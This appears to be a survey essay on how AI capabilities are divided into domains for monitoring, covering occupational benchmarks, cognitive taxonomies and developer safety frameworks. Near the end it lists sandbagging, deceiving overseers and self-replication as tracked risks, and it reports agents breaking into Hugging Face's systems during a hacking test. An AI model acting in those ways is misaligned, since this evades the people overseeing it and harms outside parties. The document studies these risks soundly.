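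Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work supports the same conclusion. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that even the two models that lead Epoch's general capabilities index fell short. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, is rated 1830 on GDPval-AA, well above the anchor. The two tests use different tasks and standards, so their results do not contradict each other, but a monitor who had only the GDPval-AA rating could easily expect too much of the model.

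Hua and colleagues would keep the work-based categories and report more precisely what a test of them covers. They ask for the activity the test represents, the conditions it sets, the product the work must produce, and the part of that product that the grading checks. The same table of figures might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and readers can't tell which from an occupation's name alone.

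Hua and colleagues apply this to a GDPval task in which the model plays a manager of federal grants and designs a tool for judging how risky each applicant is. In a real office, somebody would then have to approve the tool and file it. Hua and colleagues call the absence of those steps a "scope boundary" because they aren't part of the task or of OpenAI's claims about the test. The score is therefore good evidence about the document but no evidence about running a grant review. They reserve the term "evaluation gap" for a requirement that appears in the task or in the test makers' claims but isn't graded. The public scoring guide for this task has such a gap because it doesn't check whether the tool works for every type of applicant, which the task requires.

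This reply preserves the categories but somewhat weakens the strongest argument for them. Hua and colleagues say that broad claims about AI displacing workers need evidence from occupations and workplaces as well as test scores. Wage weights show how much money a domain involves, but even with them, a test score in that domain does not predict what will happen to the people who work in it.

### Whether wages are the right weights

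Another objection is that today's economy is a poor guide to where AI will matter. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it "a mistake" to build a general test from shares of GDP or from O\*NET. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few sectors that can earn a high return on the most capable models. Their own test covers 11 domains, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and software engineering, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection, with GDPval as an example, and adds that the strongest models are already not worth their price for many tasks.

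GDPval's own figures partly support the objection. Real estate has the largest share of GDP of the nine sectors, at 13.8%, but workers in the five occupations GDPval selected from it earn about $62 billion in total, roughly a quarter of what software developers alone earn. A sector's share of GDP is therefore only a rough guide to how much human work it involves, and an even rougher one to how much of that work AI might do.

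But GDPx lacks the independence that made occupational lists attractive. Its domains are based on a forecast of where AI will succeed, so if AI transforms government offices or insurance, the test will miss it. GDPx is useful for comparing the strongest models in the areas where buyers will pay most for them, though a list drawn up without AI in mind is more useful for detecting surprises.

### Work that no human does

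Two of the GDPx domains, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems) and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), have no occupation of their own in O\*NET. Some of that work resembles what software developers and researchers do. Work that people cannot do at all is harder to include in an occupational list, because surveys of workers won't find a job that nobody holds. An example is reading every document a large company produces in a day and noticing what has changed.

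GDPval accepted a task only after a reviewer confirmed that another member of the occupation could complete it with the materials provided. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval scores have no upper limit, because a stronger model can replace the human expert as the standard of comparison. Artificial Analysis now uses a model in that role. This change leaves room for scores to rise on the existing tasks but doesn't add tasks that humans can't do.

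The 18 activities partly solve this problem. Hua and colleagues define each one by what it transforms and what it produces, so "analysis" means turning evidence into a supported conclusion, whoever or whatever does it. Reading all of a company's documents overnight would count as analysis, though no person could do it. A monitor could record it under that category, but the category would not show that the work was new.

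## Dividing by human cognitive abilities

A monitor can use human cognitive abilities, such as reading, memory and reasoning, as domains. Psychologists see most tasks as drawing on several abilities at once. An accountant who analyses a company's figures has to read them, keep several in mind, recall the relevant rules and draw a conclusion. A nurse who works out why a patient is getting worse uses much the same abilities on different facts.

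Dividing by cognitive abilities might let a monitor predict performance on untested tasks from a few measurements. Suppose every task needs some combination of ten abilities, and a system succeeds whenever it has all the abilities the task needs. Ten abilities form 1,023 combinations (2^10 − 1), so a monitor who measured all ten could predict the outcome for 1,023 kinds of task. Some of these might be tasks that no worker does today. When a system failed, the monitor would also know which ability it lacked.

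The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-old students, prefers abilities to tasks for similar reasons. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* points out that a modern economy has thousands of distinct work tasks but relatively few basic abilities. Human abilities also change little, so a list based on them should stay usable while benchmarks become outdated. A comparison with people is also easier to understand than a test score. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of a model that scores 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, from which most policymakers can learn nothing about what the model could do in an economy.

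The prediction can fail in two ways. A system may have every ability a task needs but be unable to combine them. Elliott's *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* therefore recommends testing complete tasks as well as separate abilities. A system may also lack an ability but work around it. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues, calls these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store new memories may still work on a large program if all the code fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A monitor who looked only at the model's memory score would predict failure, and would be wrong unless the work took days or weeks and outgrew the window.

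### How psychologists found the categories

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It starts from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, more so for some pairs of tests than for others. Psychologists give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of scores correlates, and look for groups of tests whose scores correlate strongly with one another. They infer that the tests in each group draw on a shared ability.

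Suppose that people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two spatial tests (rotating a shape in the mind and solving a maze). A simple model of the scores is:

correlation between two tests = a × r × b

Here a and b are the correlations of each test with the ability behind it, and r is the correlation between the two abilities. When both tests draw on the same ability, r is 1. If a and b are 0.8 for every test, and verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5, then the two verbal tests correlate at 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind CHC, starts with the correlations between tests and works backward to the groups of tests and the values of a, b and r that best reproduce them.

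The correlation of 0.5 between verbal and spatial ability also needs explaining. Psychologists can repeat the analysis on the abilities themselves, which gives a general factor that they all share. The result is a three-level hierarchy, with many narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom, the broad abilities in the middle, and the general factor at the top.

In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, Kyllonen counts about nine abilities at the middle level. They include fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge), spatial ability, and a broad ability to retrieve ideas, which is linked to creativity. A monitor would probably choose this level, because the general factor alone would hide an uneven profile of abilities and the narrow abilities would require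 a great many tests.

CHC has more evidence behind it than most lists of domains. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it draws on over a century of factor analysis, and almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved towards its structure in the late 1990s and 2000s. They also refer readers to published criticism of the theory. Its main limitation for monitoring AI is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a glass bottle will break if it falls on concrete, so scores on a test of that knowledge would barely vary, leaving no correlations to analyse.

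### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult's cognitive versatility and proficiency. To measure progress towards it, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains and made each worth 10 points out of 100. Kevin McGrew, who wrote several of the main papers on CHC, is a co-author.

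| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
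| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reply "hello" immediately after reading a request | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

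Each domain's 10 points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2, planning 1, and adaptation (inferring a hidden rule from feedback) 1. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

*A Definition of AGI* describes the tasks behind these scores and gives examples, but it doesn't fix a set of questions. Graders use the best tests available at the time, so a domain can stay in use after one of its tests saturates. The disadvantage, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two graders can reach different totals for the same model. In August 2026 the paper's website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are well behind current models.

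Equal weights may look like a neutral choice, but they make each area's importance depend on how many domains it has. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total. If a monitor merged them into one domain and gave the remaining eight domains equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%:

(0.90 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.27 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 8 = 0.65

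The 0.27 is GPT-5's average score across the three memory domains. Merging general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics instead would lower GPT-5's overall score to 47%.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Three memory domains merged, eight equal domains | 29% | 65% | 36 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged, eight equal domains | 19% | 47% | 28 |
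| Long-term memory storage at 30%, the others equal | 21% | 44% | 23 |

Whether GPT-5 was more or less than halfway to AGI therefore depends on the weights, but it improved a great deal on GPT-4 under all four sets of weights. GPT-5 made no progress in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, but none of the totals shows this.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise both problems. They say that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. A system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia.

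### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, came out in March 2026 and also has ten categories, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception (taking in sensory information and text)
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention (focusing on what matters)
- learning (acquiring knowledge and skills)
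- memory (keeping them over time)
- reasoning (drawing valid conclusions)
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks)

The other two are composites of several basic faculties. Problem solving applies them to a particular subject, and social cognition applies them to other people.

Burnell and colleagues used experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as correlations between test scores. Studies of patients can reveal divisions that correlations might miss. For example, some people with amnesia struggle to learn new facts but can still learn a new skill through practice, which suggests that the two kinds of learning are distinct. The framework therefore lists procedural learning as a separate ability.

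The paper proposes a three-step protocol. The first step is to test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using varied formats, an independent check of the results and questions that developers have not seen. The second is to give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The third is to calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

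With these percentages, a monitor can compare a system's reasoning with its memory, which raw scores do not allow. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on every faculty would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on all ten. The share would be 1 person in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and 1 in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution. A system above the median on all ten would therefore be more evenly capable than most people.

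Percentages also stop measuring progress once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. The other two schemes have a similar limit, since the AGI score ends at 100% and the OECD's scales end at full human ability.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this makes some results hard to interpret, because a history quiz may test a system's ability to search the internet rather than its memory. They would at least let the people in the sample search too. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that hides poor recall. The same product could therefore do well on memory under one scheme and badly under the other.

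*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* profiles three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they were working with academics to build new tests. They also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. They have good theoretical reasons to expect a link, since a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects. But the main argument for using cognitive categories is that they predict performance on untested tasks, and for AI systems that is still a hypothesis.

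### Nine scales and five levels

The OECD published a test version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern physical work. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in a web search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

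A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The group ordered the levels by how difficult they are for AI and looked for qualitative differences between them, such as the step from handling objects in a tidy space to handling them in clutter. To rate current systems, it used benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems where these existed. For abilities with few formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction, the OECD relied more on expert judgment, so those ratings are closer to informed opinions than to measurements.

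The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings, which describe the state of the art in November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Examples of systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Large language models; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems for planning logistics |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go |
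| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation |

A system qualifies for a level if it reliably shows most of the abilities described for that level. Language models barely reached level 3 for language because they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not keep learning. For problem solving, language models on their own reached only level 1, according to the OECD. They could tackle some level 3 problems but were too unreliable to qualify for that level.

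Each rating is for the best kind of system on that scale, so the nine ratings together do not describe any one system. AlphaZero, for example, has a level 3 rating for creativity but can't hold a conversation. Combining all nine abilities at their current levels in a single system would be a major advance, but it would not change any of the ratings.

The ratings are also two years old. The experts considered an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, but left its successors for the next edition. The problem-solving rating in particular is out of date, given the gold-medal Olympiad results that Bengio and colleagues reported. The OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026, but in June 2026 the page for its project *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* listed a new measure that links the scales to occupations and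 no revised ratings.

Even with regular updates, five levels would be too coarse to show gradual progress. A system could improve for years within level 3 before its rating changed. The OECD chose so few levels because it wanted people outside the field to understand them, and they work well for that. They may be enough for a government that wants to know roughly which human abilities AI can reproduce, but a developer comparing two versions of a model would learn very little from them.

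### Where the lists differ

All three lists cover reasoning, vision, language, knowledge and learning, although they group them differently.

| Ability | Ten CHC-based domains | Google DeepMind's ten faculties | OECD's nine scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving | Problem solving |
| Vision | Visual processing | Part of perception | Vision |
| Language | Reading and writing; part of auditory processing | Mostly in perception and generation | Language |
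| Knowledge of facts | General knowledge | Part of memory | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Learning new things | Long-term memory storage | Learning | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Working memory | Working memory | Part of executive functions | No separate scale |
| Social ability | Spread over reasoning, knowledge and vision | Social cognition | Social interaction |
| Metacognition | No separate domain | Metacognition | Metacognition and critical thinking |
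| Mathematics | Mathematics | Split between reasoning and problem solving | No separate scale |
| Attention | No separate domain | Attention | No separate scale |
| Creativity | Partly in memory retrieval | Partly in executive functions | Creativity |
| Speed | Speed | Measured separately | No separate scale |
| Physical action | Left out | Part of generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |

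Mathematics and speed are separate domains only in the CHC-based list, attention only in Google DeepMind's, and creativity and physical work only in the OECD's. These differences partly reflect each list's purpose. The OECD wants to know how AI will affect jobs, many of which involve manual work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it.

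The treatment of learning and memory has larger consequences. Suppose a user corrects an AI assistant on Monday, and the assistant applies the correction all day but has forgotten it by Friday. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the assistant learned successfully but its memory failed. If it had never taken in the correction, that would count as a failure of learning. Under the CHC-based list, both cases would count as a weakness in long-term memory storage, which covers acquiring and keeping information.

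The OECD puts both into one scale with factual knowledge, which can hide the weakness altogether. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage. Yet the OECD put AI at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, one of the four scales on which AI got its highest rating. By the OECD's own description, systems at that level "lack real-time learning capabilities", but language models reach it because they know so many facts. A monitor who saw only the ratings might conclude that memory was one of AI's strengths.

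Social ability is harder to see in the CHC-based list. Theory of mind is worth 2 points under reasoning, knowledge relevant to empathy comes under common sense, and recognising facial expressions is a small part of vision. If a model became far better at understanding people, its total would rise by only a few points, spread over three domains. Google DeepMind's social cognition faculty would show that improvement in one place. It also includes negotiation, persuasion and deception, and Burnell and colleagues note that the last two could count as harmful capabilities.

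If language models stopped hallucinating, or presenting invented facts as true, the lists would also record this improvement in different places. The CHC-based list would raise the score for memory retrieval by up to 4 points. Google DeepMind's framework would probably count the improvement mainly as metacognition, which includes judging how likely an answer is to be correct. The OECD's scales address hallucination at level 5 for knowledge, level 5 for language and level 3 for metacognition. The experts behind the different scales evidently disagreed about how hard the problem is, and the OECD says that future versions may need to make the scales consistent.

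The lists also compare AI to different groups of people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a highly proficient, well-educated adult as the standard, while Burnell and colleagues use a cross-section of adults who finished secondary school. Some of the OECD's scales compare AI to average people and others to experts. Two monitors could therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it has reached human level.

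### Why the OECD did not adopt a single taxonomy

Elliott, who manages the OECD's project, writes that before a workshop in October 2020 his team hoped to find one comprehensive taxonomy that came with suitable tests. This seemed realistic because psychology offered so many taxonomies. But the psychologists and computer scientists at the workshop persuaded the team to combine several approaches.

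One of their arguments concerned what a test leaves out. Every test samples a few abilities and assumes that anyone who has those also has the others that competent performance requires. The assumption is often reasonable for people. An adult who can explain a difficult contract almost certainly also knows that a person can't be in two places at once, so nobody needs to test that. An AI system might be able to do the first and not the second. The tests that psychologists developed for adults therefore tend to omit things that need checking in AI, such as common sense and the ability to learn from a single example. (Whether the categories themselves, as well as the tests, suit machines is a further question.)

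Some experts looked for these missing tests in research on young children and animals, where psychologists can't take basic abilities for granted, while others started from AI. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo reviewed taxonomies from both fields and proposed his own. He chose its 14 abilities because an AI system might have some without the others.

Another argument was that separate abilities don't show whether a system can do a whole job. Elliott uses language as an example of how different kinds of tests could complement each other. A vocabulary test, taken from psychology, isolates a single ability. A Winograd schema, which AI researchers developed, tests whether a system has the common sense to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A reading task from PISA combines reading, reasoning and writing. The broadest is a German vocational exam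 that lasts several hours, in which trainee technicians build a working part from technical drawings and discuss the job aloud. A system could pass the first three and fail the last, and a list of isolated abilities would have no category for that failure.

The team then tried several methods, and the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes three. In one, the team asked computer experts to judge how AI performs on the OECD's education tests.

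The OECD eventually published a single list of nine scales, which no psychologist or AI researcher had proposed at the start. Language, knowledge and problem solving resemble the broad abilities of human psychology, while vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence correspond more closely to branches of AI research. The combination covers more of what people do at work than CHC's broad abilities would. But nobody derived the nine scales from a single statistical analysis that could show they are distinct, so the list loses some of CHC's main advantage. The problems the OECD says it still has to solve include overlap between the scales and abilities missing from them. It had also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which is in its technical report but not in the published set.

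## Dividing by routes to severe harm

AI developers' safety frameworks set out how a company will handle its models' most dangerous abilities. They start from catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a market crash caused by hackers, and deliberately track only the capabilities that could help cause one. Lists based on human abilities, by contrast, aim to cover most of what a mind can do. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

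One reason to divide capabilities this way is that thorough testing is expensive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assumes that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Failing to notice that a model has improved at weapons design could be disastrous, while missing a similar improvement in poetry would matter little. But a proper check of weapons design may require outside experts, laboratory studies and a special version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. A monitor who spread the same budget over all 41 of O\*NET's generalized activities would test each superficially.

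People can also use a category tied to a threat model to decide what to do. A ten-point rise in a mathematics score doesn't require anyone to act, but in a safety framework, crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this "if-then" structure. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

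OpenAI had to apply this structure in August 2026, when it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for such monitoring at roughly 20% of that needed to run the monitored models. Few companies would devote that much computing power to every domain on a long list.

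### From a harm to a test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, explains how the company derives its categories. Google looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. A biological attack can illustrate the steps:

1. **The harm.** Somebody releases a pathogen that kills thousands of people.
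2. **The route.** Analysts describe who would act and what they would have to do. Google's scenarios involve people with low to medium resources. OpenAI's tests follow five stages, from the first idea to the release.
3. **The least capability.** Analysts ask which parts of the route these people could not manage alone, since a model would have to supply them.
4. **The threshold.** Google sets it where the model's help would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
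5. **The test.** Google runs "early warning evaluations" based on the scenario, and gives the model the kinds of tools that a real attacker might add. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, because a model could improve before the next full assessment.

For the second step, analysts can work backward from a catastrophe or forward from what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum advises doing both, using expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

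This approach differs most from a subject heading such as "biology" in its third step. Suppose a route has five stages, and an attacker without AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but a 5% chance of completing the last. If the stages are independent, the whole attack has a 3.3% chance of success (0.9⁴ × 0.05).

| Help from the model | Average success per stage | Success of the whole attack |
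|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.3% |
| Makes the first four stages certain | 81% | 5% |
| Raises the last stage to 50% | 82% | 33% |

A monitor who averaged the five stages would rate the two models almost equally, although the attack is more than six times as likely to succeed with one as with the other. The threat model would lead the monitor to focus on the last stage.

This approach depends on knowing which stage is hardest. Real analysts have no such table of probabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of these risks are mostly qualitative. Where numbers exist, they often come from experts rather than historical data. If the experts are wrong about which stage is hardest, the resulting test may measure the wrong skill.

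### Google's four domains

Google applies the derivation to four risk domains. The first three concern misuse, and the fourth combines AI research with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for significant but not severe harm.

| Domain | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
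| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add to expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
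| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Has substantially sped up AI progress; or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

At either level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards before it releases the model to the public. At a critical level, it also needs a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, and recommends the strictest security for models that can automate AI research.

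A model reaches one of these critical levels, research acceleration, when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. An equally able model that nobody had used for research would not qualify. Google looks at its own progress for this level because it does not expect others to put much more effort than it does into AI research, whereas an attacker might work harder than Google to get dangerous biological help out of a model. But the level gives little advance warning, since the acceleration has to happen first.

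### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI publishes its criteria for choosing categories. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
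- **Severe:** the path could lead to harm on the scale OpenAI has defined.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route.

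| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
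| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI also has five Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria:

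- long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without direction)
- sandbagging (performing differently on safety tests than in real use)
- autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and gathering resources)
- undermining safeguards (for example, by deceiving its overseers)
- nuclear and radiological threats

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a revision was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical using the wording of version 2.

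The threshold also determined OpenAI's actions less strictly than a reader of version 2 might have expected. OpenAI had committed to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and let the rest continue. This is arguably consistent with the commitment, because the new rules were an attempt to specify those safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether the work met them and decided when to resume. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on September 3 with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

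### The same word for different things

OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The list's four categories are cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) published the list in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, so the second list does not replace the first.

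The Frontier Model Forum found consensus in 2025 around three domains, and every member's framework, including Anthropic's, covered at least two of them.

| Subject | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CBRN | Tracked | CBRN | CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | CBRN | Research Category | CBRN, but without thresholds of their own | CBRN |
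| Cyberattacks | Cyber | Tracked | Cyber offense | Advanced cyber threats |
| Automated AI research | Machine-learning research and misalignment | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Part of advanced autonomous behaviour |
| Escaping human control | Machine-learning research and misalignment | Several Research Categories | Loss of control | Advanced autonomous behaviour |
| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Left out | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Not a consensus domain |

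The lists all include cyberattacks and biological weapons but differ on almost everything else. Automated AI research is a separate domain in one column and part of a larger domain in the other three. A company's categories also depend partly on who will read them. OpenAI excludes manipulation from the list it designed for itself, because it says the risk does not fit the criteria, but includes it in the list it wrote for regulators.

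Some of the agreement is also only in the wording, because Google and OpenAI use "critical" to mean different things. Google's critical level for CBRN covers help for people with modest resources, which is close to what OpenAI calls High. OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats and for systems that need no human help. If each company reported that its newest model was "not critical", the two statements would rule out quite different levels of capability.

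OpenAI and Google also draw the boundaries of "cyber" differently. OpenAI includes two paths to severe cyber harm, attacks by malicious users and unauthorized action by AI agents. An example of such unauthorized action occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Google puts its cyber domain under misuse, so it would probably classify a similar event under misalignment.

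Two OpenAI documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as severe under the second framework but not the first.

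The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI compares novices who use its model with novices who have the tools of 2021, and Google compares its model with a world without generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessments in 2025, while Meta counted other companies' advanced models as part of what people could already use. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise a risk by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, though a company that uses one may have to hold back a model that adds little to what its competitors already offer.

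### Harms that nobody has imagined

A list derived from threat models contains only the threats that somebody has modelled. Google looks for "foreseeable" paths, and OpenAI's first criterion requires an identified path. A new capability that leads to catastrophe by a route no analyst has described therefore has no threshold or test.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version of the framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a threat category. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such threats become known, which he argues defeats the purpose. He is right that revision comes too late for the first harm of a new kind, but an empty category would not have helped OpenAI detect that harm either, unless somebody had the job of looking for it.

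The developers' main reply is that they review their lists. Google promises to do so at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It has published four versions in just under two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 in February, and version 3.3 took effect three months later. OpenAI has been slower. It took 16 months to move from its first version to its second, and another 16 to announce the current rewrite.

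Revising the domains frequently helps only if developers have a way to learn about new dangers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside the current domains. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it decides whether to repeat the full assessment partly by checking for large gains on general benchmarks. A monitor who tracked only the four risk domains would lack that signal, so this approach already depends on the kind of broader list it was meant to improve on. A surprising gain in some other ability would also only prompt Google to reassess the same four domains, which include biological and cyber risks, and not necessarily to ask what else the new ability makes possible.

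### Dangers that are hard to measure

OpenAI's second criterion excludes capabilities that OpenAI cannot test well, however dangerous they may be. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. They are only a Research Category partly for this reason and partly because nuclear material and specialized equipment are hard to obtain.

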